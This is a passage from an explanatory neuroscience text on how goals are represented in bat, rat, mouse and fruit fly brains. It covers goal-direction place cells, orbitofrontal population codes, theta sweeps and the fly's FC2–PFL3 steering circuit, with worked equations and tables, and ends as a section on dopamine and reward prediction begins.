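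The points were scattered widely, some of them off the maze, but they were densest near the goal in four of the five rats. When the researchers combined the cells' preferred directions, the result was a point close to the goal in every rat. So a typical cell in this group does not point at the goal, and a researcher who recorded only one could mistake the wrong platform for the goal. The firing of 81 of the 142 cells carried enough information about distance and direction to work out the position of the cell's own point, which is not the position of the goal.

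When Ormond and O'Keefe moved the food to a different platform, the points gathered around the new goal, mainly because some cells lost their points and others gained them. Another 28 cells had a point both before and after the change, and in 64 per cent of these it moved towards the new goal. The fifth rat kept going to the old platform and stopped running before the researchers had enough trials to analyse. With more trials, its cells might have shown whether the points depend on where the food is or on where the rat is trying to go. Several sessions later, the rat had learned the new goal and its points were organised around it.

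The rats also foraged for scattered food on the same maze, with all the platforms raised. Only 13 per cent of place cells were then tuned to a point, and the points no longer clustered around the goal platform. The rats ran to that platform both earlier and later in the same session, so they presumably still knew where it was while foraging. This comes closer than the moved perch to separating pursuing a goal from remembering it, but Ormond and O'Keefe could not rule out that the cells changed because the maze was arranged differently.

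The tuning of single cells might also be a side effect of theta sweeps, which are rapid sequences of activity across many place cells. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a model in which these sweeps run towards the goal. Many of the simulated cells became tuned to points near the goal, although the model was not adjusted to produce this tuning.

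### Whether the cells track the value of the goal

In both the bat and the rat experiments, the goal was also the best place in the room, so the cells might have been tracking value. *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals* (Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues, 2019) separated a place's value from its being a goal. Six rats could go to either of two unmarked zones in a round arena. If a rat stayed in a zone for two seconds, an overhead dispenser dropped food that rolled to an unpredictable spot, so the rat did not eat at the place it had to reach. In some sessions, both zones earned one pellet. In others, the two zones earned different amounts, either three pellets and one, or one pellet and none.

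The rats spent more time in the richer zone, so they had noticed the difference. But the 104 place cells that the researchers recorded did not shift their favoured places towards that zone, and their firing rates did not depend on how much reward a zone gave. About a quarter of the cells changed their firing when a zone's reward went from one pellet to three, but the changes did not last. None of the 29 cells that the researchers could test repeatedly responded consistently to value.

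Place cells that normally fired elsewhere also fired a little while the rat waited in a goal zone, at a median of 0.22 to 0.33 spikes per second, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 in matching parts of the arena that were not goals. This extra firing was about the same for rich and poor zones. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that it may confirm that the rat has reached a goal. It came after the rat had arrived, so it could not have guided the rat there.

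These results make it less likely that goal signals in the hippocampus are value signals, but they don't settle the matter for the cells in the other two experiments, because Duvelle and colleagues did not test whether their cells were tuned to goal direction. Results also vary with the task. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes a T-shaped maze with different chances of reward in its two arms, where 15 per cent of CA1 cells reflected the rat's choice and its outcome. The task also seems to affect whether place cells cluster around a goal. According to *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation*, they generally do when animals repeat the same routes, but not when animals must keep planning new ones, as Duvelle's rats did.

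### Applying the four-part test

The test's first requirement is that the activity specify the target. A single goal-direction cell does not specify it, because many targets can lie at the same angle. A group of these cells might, if the rest of the brain combines the angle with position, heading and distance, or if it can distinguish which set of cells is in use. The rat cells meet the requirement only as a group, because it is their combined preferred direction that leads to the goal.

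The test also requires the signal to last, and the bat cells' tuning held throughout a flight and while the perch was out of sight. But each cell started and stopped firing as the bat turned, so no single neuron stayed active to mark the goal.

There are only hints that the brain uses these signals to choose actions. Before a rat stepped onto the wrong platform, its goal-tuned cells had been firing less than usual when it faced the goal, even before the two options appeared. But Ormond and O'Keefe also found that the rats spent more of this time looking away from the goal, so a lapse of attention could have caused both the weaker firing and the mistake. Rats may also be able to navigate without a strong signal of this sort. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* describes rats that learned where a goal was without any extra firing or clustering of place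 fields there. It concludes that successful navigation does not require an enhanced representation of a distant goal across the hippocampus while the animal is moving.

No one has tested whether these cells meet the last requirement, that changing the activity should change what the animal pursues. Sarel and colleagues only recorded the cells' activity, as did the researchers in the two rat studies. Sarel and colleagues speculate that their cells could explain why rats with damage to the hippocampus can't find a hidden platform in a pool of water, but those rats may fail because they don't know where they are.

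An experimenter could test this directly by waiting until a bat was flying to a perch in the centre of the room, then activating the cells that normally fire when a second perch, behind the curtain, is on its left. If the bat only turned left, the cells would be steering it without setting its goal. If it flew around the curtain and landed on the hidden perch, the cells would be helping to determine its goal.

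## Goals held as patterns across many neurons

No single bat or rat cell described so far specifies a goal, but a goal could still be present in the way that many cells' firing rates combine. Suppose a rat is running up the stem of a T-shaped maze towards either the left well or the right one, and two neurons, A and B, fire at these rates in spikes per second:

| | Heading for left well | Heading for right well |
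|---|---|---|
| Near the start | A 12, B 8 | A 8, B 12 |
| Halfway up | A 16, B 12 | A 12, B 16 |

If A is firing at 12, the rat could be near the start and heading for the left well, or halfway up and heading for the right one. B's firing rate is ambiguous in the same way. But wherever the rat is, A − B is 4 when it is heading left and −4 when it is heading right. A + B is 20 near the start and 28 halfway up, whichever well the rat is heading for.

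Researchers describe this geometrically. If each neuron's firing rate is one axis of a graph, the activity at any moment is a point, and A − B measures how far the point lies along one direction. With 200 neurons, the graph has 200 dimensions, and a direction is a list of 200 weights, one per neuron. Two directions, w and v, are at right angles when Σ wᵢvᵢ = 0, as (1, −1) and (1, 1) are. Activity can then change along one direction without changing along the other, so the same neurons can encode both the goal and the rat's position without mixing them up.

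A common way to find such a direction is linear discriminant analysis. It picks the weights w that maximise

wᵀS_b w / wᵀS_w w,

where S_b describes how far apart the average activity is for different goals, and S_w describes how much activity scatters between trips to the same goal. This always returns some direction, even from pure noise, so it needs the same check on left-out trips as any decoder.

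### A destination in orbitofrontal cortex

Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, looked for such a pattern in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of frontal cortex above the eyes that is better known for activity that varies with the value of options. Their rats ran in near darkness on a straight two-metre track with ten wells. Only two wells gave water at any one time, and the rats had to alternate between them, licking for one to two seconds before the water came. The rewarded pair changed after at least six correct choices in a row. The researchers recorded 68 to 328 neurons at once, in 18 sessions with four rats.

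Most of the neurons fired more as the rat approached its chosen well, at rates that depended on the well. A decoder could identify the well the rat was licking, even when the rat had come from the other direction or from a well it had not previously been paired with. The same decoder did significantly worse on wells the rat only ran over, so the activity did not just track position.

While the rat stood at one well, the decoder for its next destination matched the neural activity to that well. Around the time the rat set off, the match switched abruptly to the well where the rat would stop. Averaged over trips, the destination could be decoded from 1.1 seconds before the rat moved until the end of the run. The wells in between scored lower throughout.

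Hiroshi Ito, who led the research, describes this in the Max Planck Society's *The goal in mind* as the pattern from earlier visits re-emerging when the animal decides to go back. That is slightly simplified, because the whole pattern need not return. Basu and colleagues trained the destination decoder on activity from both the start and the end of journeys, so it relied on features common to both. It also worked on trips left out of the training, which shows that such common features exist.

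Individual neurons changed their firing a lot during a run. If you plot the activity of all the neurons together, it traces a path. The paths for different wells have similar shapes but stay apart, and the main direction separating them is nearly at right angles to the direction in which the activity moves. A goal signal can therefore last for a whole journey even though hardly any neuron fires steadily.

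Basu and colleagues also tested whether activity at the start of the run was enough to determine what came later. They modelled the goal-related part of the activity as

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₁A,

where x lists the firing rates and A is a table of weights. They refitted A for each half second but used the same weights for every destination, so only the starting point could send the simulated activity towards one well rather than another. Starting from the recorded activity at the moment the rat moved, the model produced paths over the next 2.5 seconds from which a decoder could identify the destination. It also worked on trips to the wrong well. So the network may need to receive the goal only once, at departure, and its own dynamics can carry the goal from there.

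Errors are especially useful here because the rat is heading for a different well from the one due to give a reward. On those trips, the decoder identified the well where the rat was about to stop as accurately as it did on correct trips. Errors also help with a confound that the track creates. If wells 3 and 7 are giving rewards, a rat running from 3 towards the higher numbers should always be going to 7, so the current pair and the running direction together would identify the goal. The researchers controlled for running direction, speed, acceleration and distance separately, but not for this combination. If the rat stops at well 5 instead, the combination still indicates 7, whereas the activity on error trips matched the well where the rat stopped. This doesn't rule out the confound if the rat had gone back to running between the previous pair of wells, since activity marking that pair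 would give the same result.

### Disturbing the pattern

To test whether this activity affects where rats go, Basu and colleagues first silenced orbitofrontal neurons with a drug, and the rats chose the wrong well more often. Then, in three other rats, they gave orbitofrontal neurons a light-sensitive protein so that laser pulses from implanted fibres would make them fire. Six seconds of pulses caused more errors at the start of a run than when the rat began to lick. The rats had largely recovered by the next trip, so they had not forgotten which wells gave rewards. Basu told the Max Planck Society that one rat, which had been performing almost perfectly, walked past a correct well to a wrong one.

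This is good evidence that the region helps determine the destination, and that it matters most when the destination pattern is forming. It doesn't show that the pattern sets the destination. The laser drove neurons regardless of which well they favoured, so it could disrupt the pattern but not replace it with the pattern for another well.

Later recordings suggest that orbitofrontal activity tracks changing goals better than hippocampal activity does. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity*, recorded from the medial orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampal area CA1 while five rats learned two new hidden food sites each day. Orbitofrontal activity changed more with learning, while CA1 activity indicated the rat's location more precisely. But Li and colleagues counted a neuron as goal-related if it fired most in a patch of the maze that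 overlapped a food site, so their measure covers activity when the rat is at a goal but not while it is heading there.

### A direction for the current set of wells

Ito's group used a similar ten-well track to study how the hippocampus keeps one map of a place while an animal pursues different goals in it. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026), Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues trained rats to visit both ends of the track, stopping at a well in the middle in each direction. The middle well stayed the same for a block of 4 to 15 rounds, switched to a different one for the second block, and switched back for the third. The rats chose correctly 86 per cent of the time.

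The researchers recorded 1,861 CA1 neurons in nine rats. Most of the place cells kept their preferred places when the middle well changed. A decoder trained on all the blocks together located the rat to within about 13 centimetres on average, as accurately as separate decoders for each block. But about 40 per cent of the place cells that kept their places fired at a different rate in the second block.

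Golipour and colleagues then split the CA1 activity into directions that varied with the rat's position and a direction that varied with the block. The two main position directions accounted for 40.1 per cent of the variance, and the block direction for only 4.9 per cent. The block direction was nearly at right angles to the other two. Activity along it was enough to identify which middle well was in use but carried little information about position, and the opposite was true of the position directions. A researcher who kept only the largest sources of variation could therefore discard a usable signal.

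The researchers found a similar signal in two regions that connect with the hippocampus, recording from three rats for each region. One was the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. The other was the nucleus reuniens, a small part of the thalamus, deep in the brain, that links the prefrontal cortex to CA1. A decoder given any two seconds of activity could identify the block's arrangement of goals about 75 per cent of the time in both regions and 71 per cent in CA1, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was about as accurate when the rat was licking at a well as when it was running, although CA1 activity usually changes a great deal when a rat stops.

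When the original middle well came back in the third block, the original state came back too. Brain activity drifts over time, so any two blocks would look different from drift alone. But steady drift would make the third block less similar to the first than the second was, and the third block was more similar. The researchers trained the decoder to group the first and third blocks together against the second, which gave it an advantage. To measure this advantage, they divided single blocks into three stretches and treated these as if the goals had changed and changed back. The decoder did significantly better on the real changes.

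Golipour and colleagues use "goal state" to mean the arrangement of rewarded wells in a block, not the well the rat is going to next. They tried to decode the next well from prefrontal and reuniens activity at the start of each run, but did no better than chance. The state also differed between blocks when the rat ran to an end of the track, although both ends were goals in every block. A signal for the rat's current destination should have been the same on those runs.

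The researchers then used light to silence neurons in the nucleus reuniens of four rats while recording from CA1. The decoder's accuracy in identifying the goal arrangement from 150 CA1 neurons fell from 72.8 to 65.6 per cent, but CA1 activity still indicated the rat's position as well as before. While a rat waits to set off, its place cells often fire in rapid sequences that trace out part of the track. Before runs to the middle well, these sequences normally concentrate on the stretch leading to that well, but they extended less towards it when the nucleus was silenced.

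The silencing did not detectably change what the rats did. They were correct 86.5 per cent of the time with silencing and 89.5 per cent without it, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance, and they ran at about the same speed. The CA1 signal may play no part in choosing a well on this track. Golipour and colleagues point to earlier work in which rats with hippocampal damage learned and performed normally on the same maze, and suggest that the signal helps with planning in more complicated places. But the silencing only weakened the signal in CA1, and the experiment did not test whether it affected the state in the prefrontal cortex, which the rats could have continued to use.

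### Theta sweeps

A pattern across neurons can also lie in the order in which they fire. When a rat moves about, the voltage in its hippocampus rises and falls 6 to 12 times a second, a rhythm called theta. Place cells tend to fire in sequence within each cycle. Suppose cells A, B, C and D fire most at successive spots along a track, and the rat is at B's spot. In about a tenth of a second, A fires, then B, then C, then D, and the sequence starts again in the next cycle. If you decode position from slices of activity lasting 14 to 28 milliseconds, you see a theta sweep, in which the decoded position starts near the rat or just behind it and moves rapidly forward while the rat barely moves.

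On a narrow track a sweep towards the goal is also a sweep in the direction of travel. Yu and colleagues therefore went back to Ormond and O'Keefe's recordings from the maze of rising platforms, where rats often faced or moved away from the goal. They extracted 137,651 sweeps from five rats and measured how tightly the sweep directions clustered around the direction of the goal:

R = (1/N) √[(Σ cos θᵢ)² + (Σ sin θᵢ)²],

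where θᵢ is the angle between sweep i and the goal. R is 1 if all the sweeps make the same angle with the goal and close to 0 if they are evenly spread. The sweeps clustered around the direction of the goal more than around the direction of movement, and only weakly around the direction of the head. When a rat was moving away from the goal, its sweeps tended to run backwards past it, towards the goal.

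The sweeps also pointed more closely at the goal in the five seconds before a correct choice of platform than before an incorrect one. The rat could not yet know which platforms were about to rise, so the sweeps were not plans for a particular step. Distance could have distorted this comparison, because rats made more mistakes when far from the goal, and sweeps were more tightly clustered there. Yu and colleagues corrected for distance in two ways, and the difference remained both times. But the difference comes from only five rats, and it is a correlation, so something else, such as how engaged the rat was, might have improved both the sweeps and the choices.

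About 23 per cent of the recorded neurons were tuned to the goal's direction, but they fired at the same rate during sweeps towards the goal as during other sweeps. The information was in the timing of the spikes. If three place cells each fire once in a cycle, their firing rates are the same whether they fire in the order A, B, C or C, B, A, but the sweeps run in opposite directions. A decoder that counted spikes over half a second would miss this difference.

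When four of the rats learned a new goal, their sweeps favoured it over the old one. In another maze, four other rats alternated between running to a fixed home well and searching for food at random wells. Their sweeps were about twice as strongly aligned with the goal on the runs home as on the searches. So the sweeps depend on the task as well as on the layout of the maze.

A sweep is still a poor candidate for a stored goal. It lasts about a tenth of a second, and its direction has to change as the rat moves around the goal, as does the angle that the bats' goal-direction cells measure. Yu and colleagues' model also supports this view, because it produces goal-directed sweeps only if another part of the brain supplies the goal's direction. Without that input, its sweeps alternate between the left and right of the direction of movement.

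The researchers leave open where the input comes from, but suggest the retrosplenial cortex, at the back of the brain, or the medial prefrontal cortex. Golipour and colleagues' failure to decode the next well from prefrontal activity is at most weak evidence against the medial prefrontal cortex. The platform maze had only one goal at a time, so a prefrontal state that marked the current arrangement of goals would also have identified the destination.

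### Progress towards any goal

Some frontal neurons track the pursuit of a goal but not which goal it is. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) trained mice to collect water from four places on a three-by-three grid in a fixed order, then start again at the first. The places changed from task to task, but the mice always had to visit four in a loop. Experienced mice often went straight from the fourth place back to the first, even on their first round of a new task.

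The researchers measured progress as the share of the time between two rewards that had already passed:

progress = (t − t_last) / (t_next − t_last).

In seven mice, 74 per cent of neurons in the medial frontal cortex were tuned to progress, meaning the fraction of a trip the mouse had completed. A cell that fired in the last third of one trip generally did so on the others too, whatever the destination or duration. The last third begins after six seconds on a nine-second trip and after ten seconds on a fifteen-second trip. Speed, distance and elapsed time did not explain the tuning.

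These goal-progress cells are good evidence that the brain organises behaviour around goals, but their activity does not show which goal an animal is pursuing. If you knew only that a mouse was two thirds of the way to its next reward, you could not say where it was going.

El-Gaby and colleagues found that some of the same cells fired a fixed number of steps around the loop after the mouse had visited a particular place, such as one reward after it drank at location 1. Since the loop has four rewards, the mouse should then return to location 1 three rewards later. A group of such cells, with different places and delays, could hold the whole upcoming route at once.

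When one of these cells fired more strongly at its usual moment, the mouse was more likely to return to that cell's place later in the loop, sometimes tens of seconds afterwards. This held even after the researchers accounted for the mouse's choices on the previous ten rounds. The effect is not large, and many cells did not fit the pattern. Each cell's place and delay, worked out from some tasks, correctly predicted its preferred stage of the loop in a new task 39 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. The researchers have proposed, but not yet tried, stimulating these cells to see whether a mouse makes a particular choice much later.

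### Stored goal or marker of context

A direction in population activity could be a stored goal in distributed form. Nothing in the definition requires a stored goal to sit in one cell or one small patch of tissue. It has to be a distinct state that something could change separately from the rest, and right angles make that possible. If the rest of the brain reads the rat's position by weighting the neurons with v, and activity shifts by an amount a along a goal direction w at right angles to v, the reading becomes

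Σ vᵢ(rᵢ + awᵢ) = Σ vᵢrᵢ,

which is what it was before. The shift could redirect the rat without confusing it about where it is, as the four-part test requires. This only works if the brain uses something close to the weights that researchers calculate, which none of these experiments establishes.

The same direction could instead mark context (which block or task the animal is in). Whenever the goals change, so do the animal's recent history, its memory of where it last found water and perhaps its expectations. Activity that varies with any of these will differ between blocks, and discriminant analysis will find it.

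The state that Golipour and colleagues found is better interpreted as context than as a goal. It didn't identify the next well, and it differed between blocks even when the rat was running to the same place. The state could reasonably be taken to specify a larger goal, collecting water from a particular set of three wells. But each session had only two arrangements of wells, so any signal that distinguished the second block from the others would have produced the same result. A better test would use many arrangements and check whether the state for a new one could be predicted from its wells.

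The orbitofrontal pattern is a stronger candidate for a stored goal. It changed from one run to the next within a block, so it can't only be marking the block. It lasted for the whole run and matched the rat's destination even when the rat was wrong. Disturbing the region as the pattern formed sent rats to the wrong wells. The pattern hasn't passed the last part of the test, because nobody has replaced the pattern for one well with the pattern for another and watched where the rat went.

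Both readings may be right about different parts of the brain. A rat that knows which wells currently give reward and which one it just left has enough information to work out where to go next. A lasting prefrontal state could supply the set of rewarded wells, and the orbitofrontal cortex could select one at each departure and represent it until the rat arrives.

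## A goal direction in the fruit fly that experimenters can set

Researchers have come closer to replacing one goal signal with another in the fruit fly than in the rat. They moved the activity that marks the direction a fly is trying to walk in, and the fly changed direction. Flies are easier to work with than rats because researchers have mapped the wiring of the fly's small brain, and genetic tools let them record from or activate one type of neuron at a time.

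A hungry, warm fly that can see a single landmark will often walk straight for hundreds of body lengths, keeping a fixed angle to the landmark. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues studied this behaviour in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (2024), using flies held in place on a floating ball. When a fly turned the ball, a bright bar on the surrounding screen moved as the sun would appear to move if the fly itself had turned. Different flies kept different angles, and no direction led to food, so value could not explain which angle a fly chose. The fly's goal here is to travel in a certain direction, not to reach a certain place.

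### The circuit

The neurons involved are in the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain. EPG neurons act as a compass. They form a ring, and at any moment one part of the ring is much more active than the rest. This bump of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns, so its position gives the fly's heading. FC2 neurons lie in columns across a structure called the fan-shaped body, and each column corresponds to a different direction. They also have a bump of activity, and Mussells Pires and colleagues proposed that its position gives the direction the fly is trying to go. Both directions are relative to the landmark, not the fly's body.

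EPG and FC2 neurons connect to the 24 PFL3 neurons. Half of the PFL3 neurons send their output to the right side of the brain, where it promotes right turns, and the other half send theirs to the left side, where it promotes left turns. PFL2 neurons receive almost the same inputs but send their output to both sides. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a wiring map of the region, suggested from this layout that PFL3 neurons turn the fly towards a goal and that PFL2 neurons drive it forwards. Later experiments supported the suggested role for PFL3 neurons but not the one for PFL2 neurons.

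### Separating the goal from the heading

A fly walking straight is facing its goal direction, so its heading and goal are the same. To separate them, Mussells Pires and colleagues abruptly moved the bar by 90 degrees every two minutes and held it there for two seconds. To the fly, this looked as if it had been turned on the spot. It often slowed down and then turned back to its old heading, which suggests that its goal had not changed.

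The EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees on average, in 14 trials with five flies. The FC2 bump did not measurably move, in 17 trials with seven flies. It moved quickly at other times, so it wasn't too slow to follow the jump.

These numbers are small because the researchers used only 7 per cent of the trials. In those trials the signal was clear, and the fly had been walking straight and then returned to within 30 degrees of its old heading. When they dropped the requirements about the fly's behaviour, they could use 59 per cent of the trials, and the results were much the same.

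The FC2 bump might still have been a record of the fly's recent heading, because an average heading over the past half minute would also barely move during a two-second jump. The researchers had to move the bump themselves to show that it guides the fly.

### Setting the direction with light

Mussells Pires and colleagues gave FC2 neurons a light-sensitive protein and used a laser to activate one of two patches of the fan-shaped body. The full width of the fan-shaped body covers 360 degrees, and the patches were about half that width apart, so they should correspond to nearly opposite directions. The predicted difference, based on their exact positions, was 173 degrees. The researchers activated one patch for 30 seconds, waited a minute, and then activated the other.

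In 16 flies, the average headings for the two patches differed by 166 degrees. Ten control flies without the light-sensitive protein did not switch between opposite directions in this way. Flies took longer to reach the new direction when they started further from it, as you would expect if the laser had set a direction to steer towards. If it had triggered a turn of fixed size, their final headings would have depended on where they started.

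Activating the same patch sent a given fly in a consistent direction, but that direction varied between flies. Each fly's compass is aligned arbitrarily with the landmark, so the same position in the brain can correspond to "towards the bar" in one fly and "away from it" in another. The researchers could therefore set the angle between the two directions, but they could not predict from a patch's position alone which way a new fly would go.

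### How the circuit works out which way to turn

Suppose a fly's goal direction is 90° and its heading is 60°, measured clockwise as on a compass, so it needs to turn 30° to the right. The PFL3 neurons receive two copies of the heading, one shifted clockwise and the other anticlockwise. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) puts the shift at 67.5°, based on the wiring. The clockwise copy is therefore at 127.5°, which is 37.5° from the goal, and the anticlockwise copy is at −7.5°, which is 97.5° from the goal. The right-hand PFL3 cells receive the clockwise copy, which is closer to the goal, so they are more active and the fly turns right.

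A simple model shows how neurons could measure the match. Let each side have N cells, with preferred goal directions φ spread evenly round the circle. Each cell adds a goal input to a heading input and squares the sum:

right cell = [cos(φ − G) + cos(φ − H − s)]²

left cell = [cos(φ − G) + cos(φ − H + s)]²

where G is the goal, H the heading and s the shift. Multiplying out each expression gives two squared cosines and twice their product. Over all N cells, each squared cosine adds up to N/2 whatever the angles are, while the product terms depend on how well the two inputs line up. The totals are

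R = N[1 + cos(G − H − s)]

L = N[1 + cos(G − H + s)]

and the difference between them is

R − L = 2N sin(s) sin(G − H).

So the turning signal is proportional to sin(goal − heading). With 12 cells on each side, the fly heading 60° with a goal of 90° has R = 21.5 and L = 10.4 in arbitrary units. R − L is 11.1, which is positive, so the fly turns right.

If the cells only added their inputs, with no squaring, the positive and negative parts of each cosine would cancel across the population, and both totals would be zero whatever the goal was.

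### Facing exactly the wrong way

The turning signal is zero both when the fly faces its goal and when it faces directly away, because the sine of 180° is also zero. Engineers call the második case false nulling. Facing away is less stable than facing the goal, because any small deviation produces a signal that turns the fly toward the goal. But that signal is weak at first, so a fly relying on PFL3 neurons alone would be slow to turn round.

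Real flies are not slow to do this. When Westeinde and colleagues jumped the bar by 180°, the flies turned at least as fast as they did after jumps of 90°. The PFL2 neurons offer an explanation. Their copy of the heading is shifted by 180°, so in the simple model their total activity is

P = N[1 − cos(G − H)],

which is zero when the fly faces its goal and highest when it faces the opposite way.

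| Heading, with goal at 90° | Right PFL3 | Left PFL3 | Right minus left | PFL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° (facing the goal) | 16.6 | 16.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 21.5 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 1.6 |
| 0° | 23.1 | 0.9 | 22.2 | 12.0 |
| 300° | 13.6 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 22.4 |
| 270° (facing away) | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0 | 24.0 |

The PFL2 neurons act equally on both sides, so they cannot choose a direction, but they can amplify the choice that the PFL3 neurons have made. Suppose a steering neuron on each side adds its PFL3 input to the PFL2 input, with weight w, and squares the sum. The difference between the two sides is then

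(R + wP)² − (L + wP)² = (R − L)(R + L + 2wP).

Westeinde and colleagues set w to 4 in their own model because PFL2 neurons make about four times as many connections at this stage as PFL3 neurons. With that weight, the final signal is more than four times as strong at a heading of 300° as at 60°, even though the PFL3 difference is the same at both. Large errors therefore produce fast turns, and small ones produce gentle turns that are less likely to overshoot. The signal is still zero at exactly 270°, so the fly needs a random nudge to start turning.

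In recordings from 33 flies, PFL2 activity was lowest when a fly faced its goal and highest when it faced away, which fits this account. When Westeinde and colleagues activated PFL2 neurons chemically, the flies turned, often in an unpredictable direction. Flies that had been walking forwards also stepped backwards, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier idea that these cells drive the fly forwards.

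### Comparing the simple model with the published ones

Squaring is convenient for the algebra but unrealistic in one respect. A cell with two strongly negative inputs would fire as much as a cell with two strongly positive ones, whereas a real neuron would fall silent. Mussells Pires and colleagues instead fitted the curve

f(x) = a log(1 + exp(b(x + c))),

which stays near zero for low inputs and then rises. They also found that the goal input was only 0.63 times as strong as the heading input. Westeinde and colleagues used a different curve with a similar shape.

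These changes make little difference to the result. Two cosines add up to a single cosine wave, which is taller when the two line up better. Any curve that gets steeper as its input rises gives a larger total for the taller wave, so the two sides still balance only when the fly faces the goal or directly away from it. With the fitted values and evenly spaced cells, the right-hand cells in the worked example fire about 18 times a second on average and the left-hand cells about 12. That difference is 49 per cent of the difference at 90° off course, compared with 50 per cent for an exact sine.

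The exact shift does not seem crucial either. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* reports that several patterns of shift give a left-right difference that reflects the gap between heading and goal. The shift that best fit the recordings by Mussells Pires and colleagues was 48° instead of the 67.5° expected from the wiring, perhaps because of errors in measuring each cell's preferred heading. Their model explained 95 per cent of the variation in the cells' average responses but only about 30 per cent of the moment-to-moment variation in single cells, much of which was probably random spiking noise.

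### Applying the four-part test

The FC2 bump specifies a target, as long as the target is a direction. It is distinct from heading, and reward did not vary in the experiments. The bump is also more like a thermostat's setting than the angle measured by the bats' goal-direction cells is. In the fly, the summed PFL3 activity on each side depends on a similar angle, which the circuit works out from the separate FC2 bump.

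The evidence that the bump lasts is weaker. The bump stayed in place during straight walking and through the two-second jumps, but it faded when flies slowed down, and it sometimes drifted while a fly kept the same direction over a longer period. Mussells Pires and colleagues conclude that FC2 activity need not be where the fly stores its goal.

There is good evidence that the brain uses the FC2 signal. FC2 neurons connect directly to PFL3 neurons, whose response to a given heading changes with the fly's goal. PFL3 activity rose on one side about a tenth of a second before the fly turned to that side, and activating the cells on one side usually made the fly turn that way. Activating similar-looking neurons with different connections did not have this effect. Other signals may also influence turning. According to *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, one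 of the steering neurons that PFL3 cells drive also receives signals about smell and temperature.

The laser experiment meets the last requirement better than any experiment on the mammalian signals described so far, because it replaced one goal direction with another and the flies pursued the new one. Their compass and steering must have kept working for them to hold a steady course. But the researchers tested only two widely separated patches in each fly. Moving the bump in small steps would show whether the fly's direction changes by matching amounts, as Ward's condition of specificity requires.

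### Where the direction comes from

The goal signal "only explains what the flies will do in the next few seconds", according to Rockefeller University's *How fruit flies control the brain's "steering wheel"*, an account of the research by Mussells Pires and colleagues. Flies can remember a direction for longer than that. In another experiment by the group, air blew for 30 seconds from one of six directions and the flies turned into it. The researchers then stopped the air and suddenly moved the bar by 180°, and the flies turned back to the direction the wind had come from. Flies with silenced EPG neurons could still face into the wind while it blew but could not return to that direction afterwards. Blocking the output of roughly 10 of the 24 PFL3 neurons reduced the number of directions that flies could hold by about one, close to the model's prediction.

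The fly might keep such a memory in the strength of the connections onto FC2 neurons, or in some chemical state inside them. Recordings of FC2 activity would not necessarily show either. Westeinde and colleagues add that dozens of other cell types in the fan-shaped body have the right anatomy to represent a goal direction, so a fly might store several at once.

*A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siliciano, Minni and colleagues, 2026) describes flies that used a remembered direction to follow a smell. The flies walked on a ball in darkness while air blew from a constant direction. They followed the edge of a virtual corridor of vinegar odour, repeatedly walking out into clean air and coming back. When the researchers removed the corridor while a fly was outside it, the fly kept walking in the direction that had previously led back to the odour, sometimes for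 hundreds of millimetres. The flies seemed to remember which way the edge lay but not how far away it was.

In six flies, Siliciano and colleagues recorded EPG and FC2 activity together. When a fly was outside the odour, its FC2 bump began to point towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way, so the bump cannot just be an average of recent headings. Silencing FC2 neurons made the flies worse at getting back to the odour. Inside the odour, the FC2 bump followed the fly's current heading, so anyone who tried to decode a goal from it then would only recover that heading.

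Siliciano and colleagues suggest that each time a fly crosses the edge, its brain stores the heading as a pattern of connection strengths in the fan-shaped body, but they have not observed these connections changing. Another possible source of the goal direction is the PFN neurons, which combine the fly's heading with information about wind or visual motion. In *Continuous integration of heading and goal directions guides steering*, Crown, Wu and colleagues activated random subsets of these neurons and found that the direction in which flies turned tended to depend on which side had more active cells. This shows that PFN neurons can influence steering, but not that they do so by setting the FC2 bump.

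### A goal or a set-point for steering

The FC2 bump is clearly a set-point for steering. A set-point is the value toward which a control system adjusts some quantity, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. The bump also counts as a stored goal, at least while the fly is walking and the bump is steady, but only in a thin sense, because you can't tell from it why the fly is heading that way. Similarly, an autopilot set to due east holds the same course whether the pilot wants to reach a city or avoid a storm.

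Over several minutes, the flies following the odour made their way along the corridor towards the source, while the FC2 bump changed direction every time they left or re-entered the corridor. It makes more sense to say that the fly was trying to reach the source, and that the bump gave the direction to walk in for the moment. If the bump were the fly's whole goal, the fly would have been changing its goal every few seconds.

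The fly may not separately represent the source of the odour. Siliciano and colleagues built a model in which simulated flies switch between leaving the odour and returning to it, and remember only the directions in which they last crossed its edge. They followed the corridor much as real flies did, and could also find the source of a more natural, broken-up plume. Nothing in the model represents the source or the aim of reaching it. If real flies work the same way, their direction of travel is a stored goal that an experimenter can change with a laser, while reaching the food is a tacit goal.

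## Dopamine and the error in predicting reward

The bats and rats described so far headed for places where they had learned to find food or water. Much of what neuroscientists know about this kind of learning comes from studying dopamine neurons. These midbrain cells release dopamine in many other regions, including the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. The neurons' activity closely resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning, so they are an obvious place to look for an animal's goals.

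Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys in the 1980s and 1990s. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes how the neurons' activity changed with training. At first, most of them fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on, and the neurons responded to the light but no longer to the juice.

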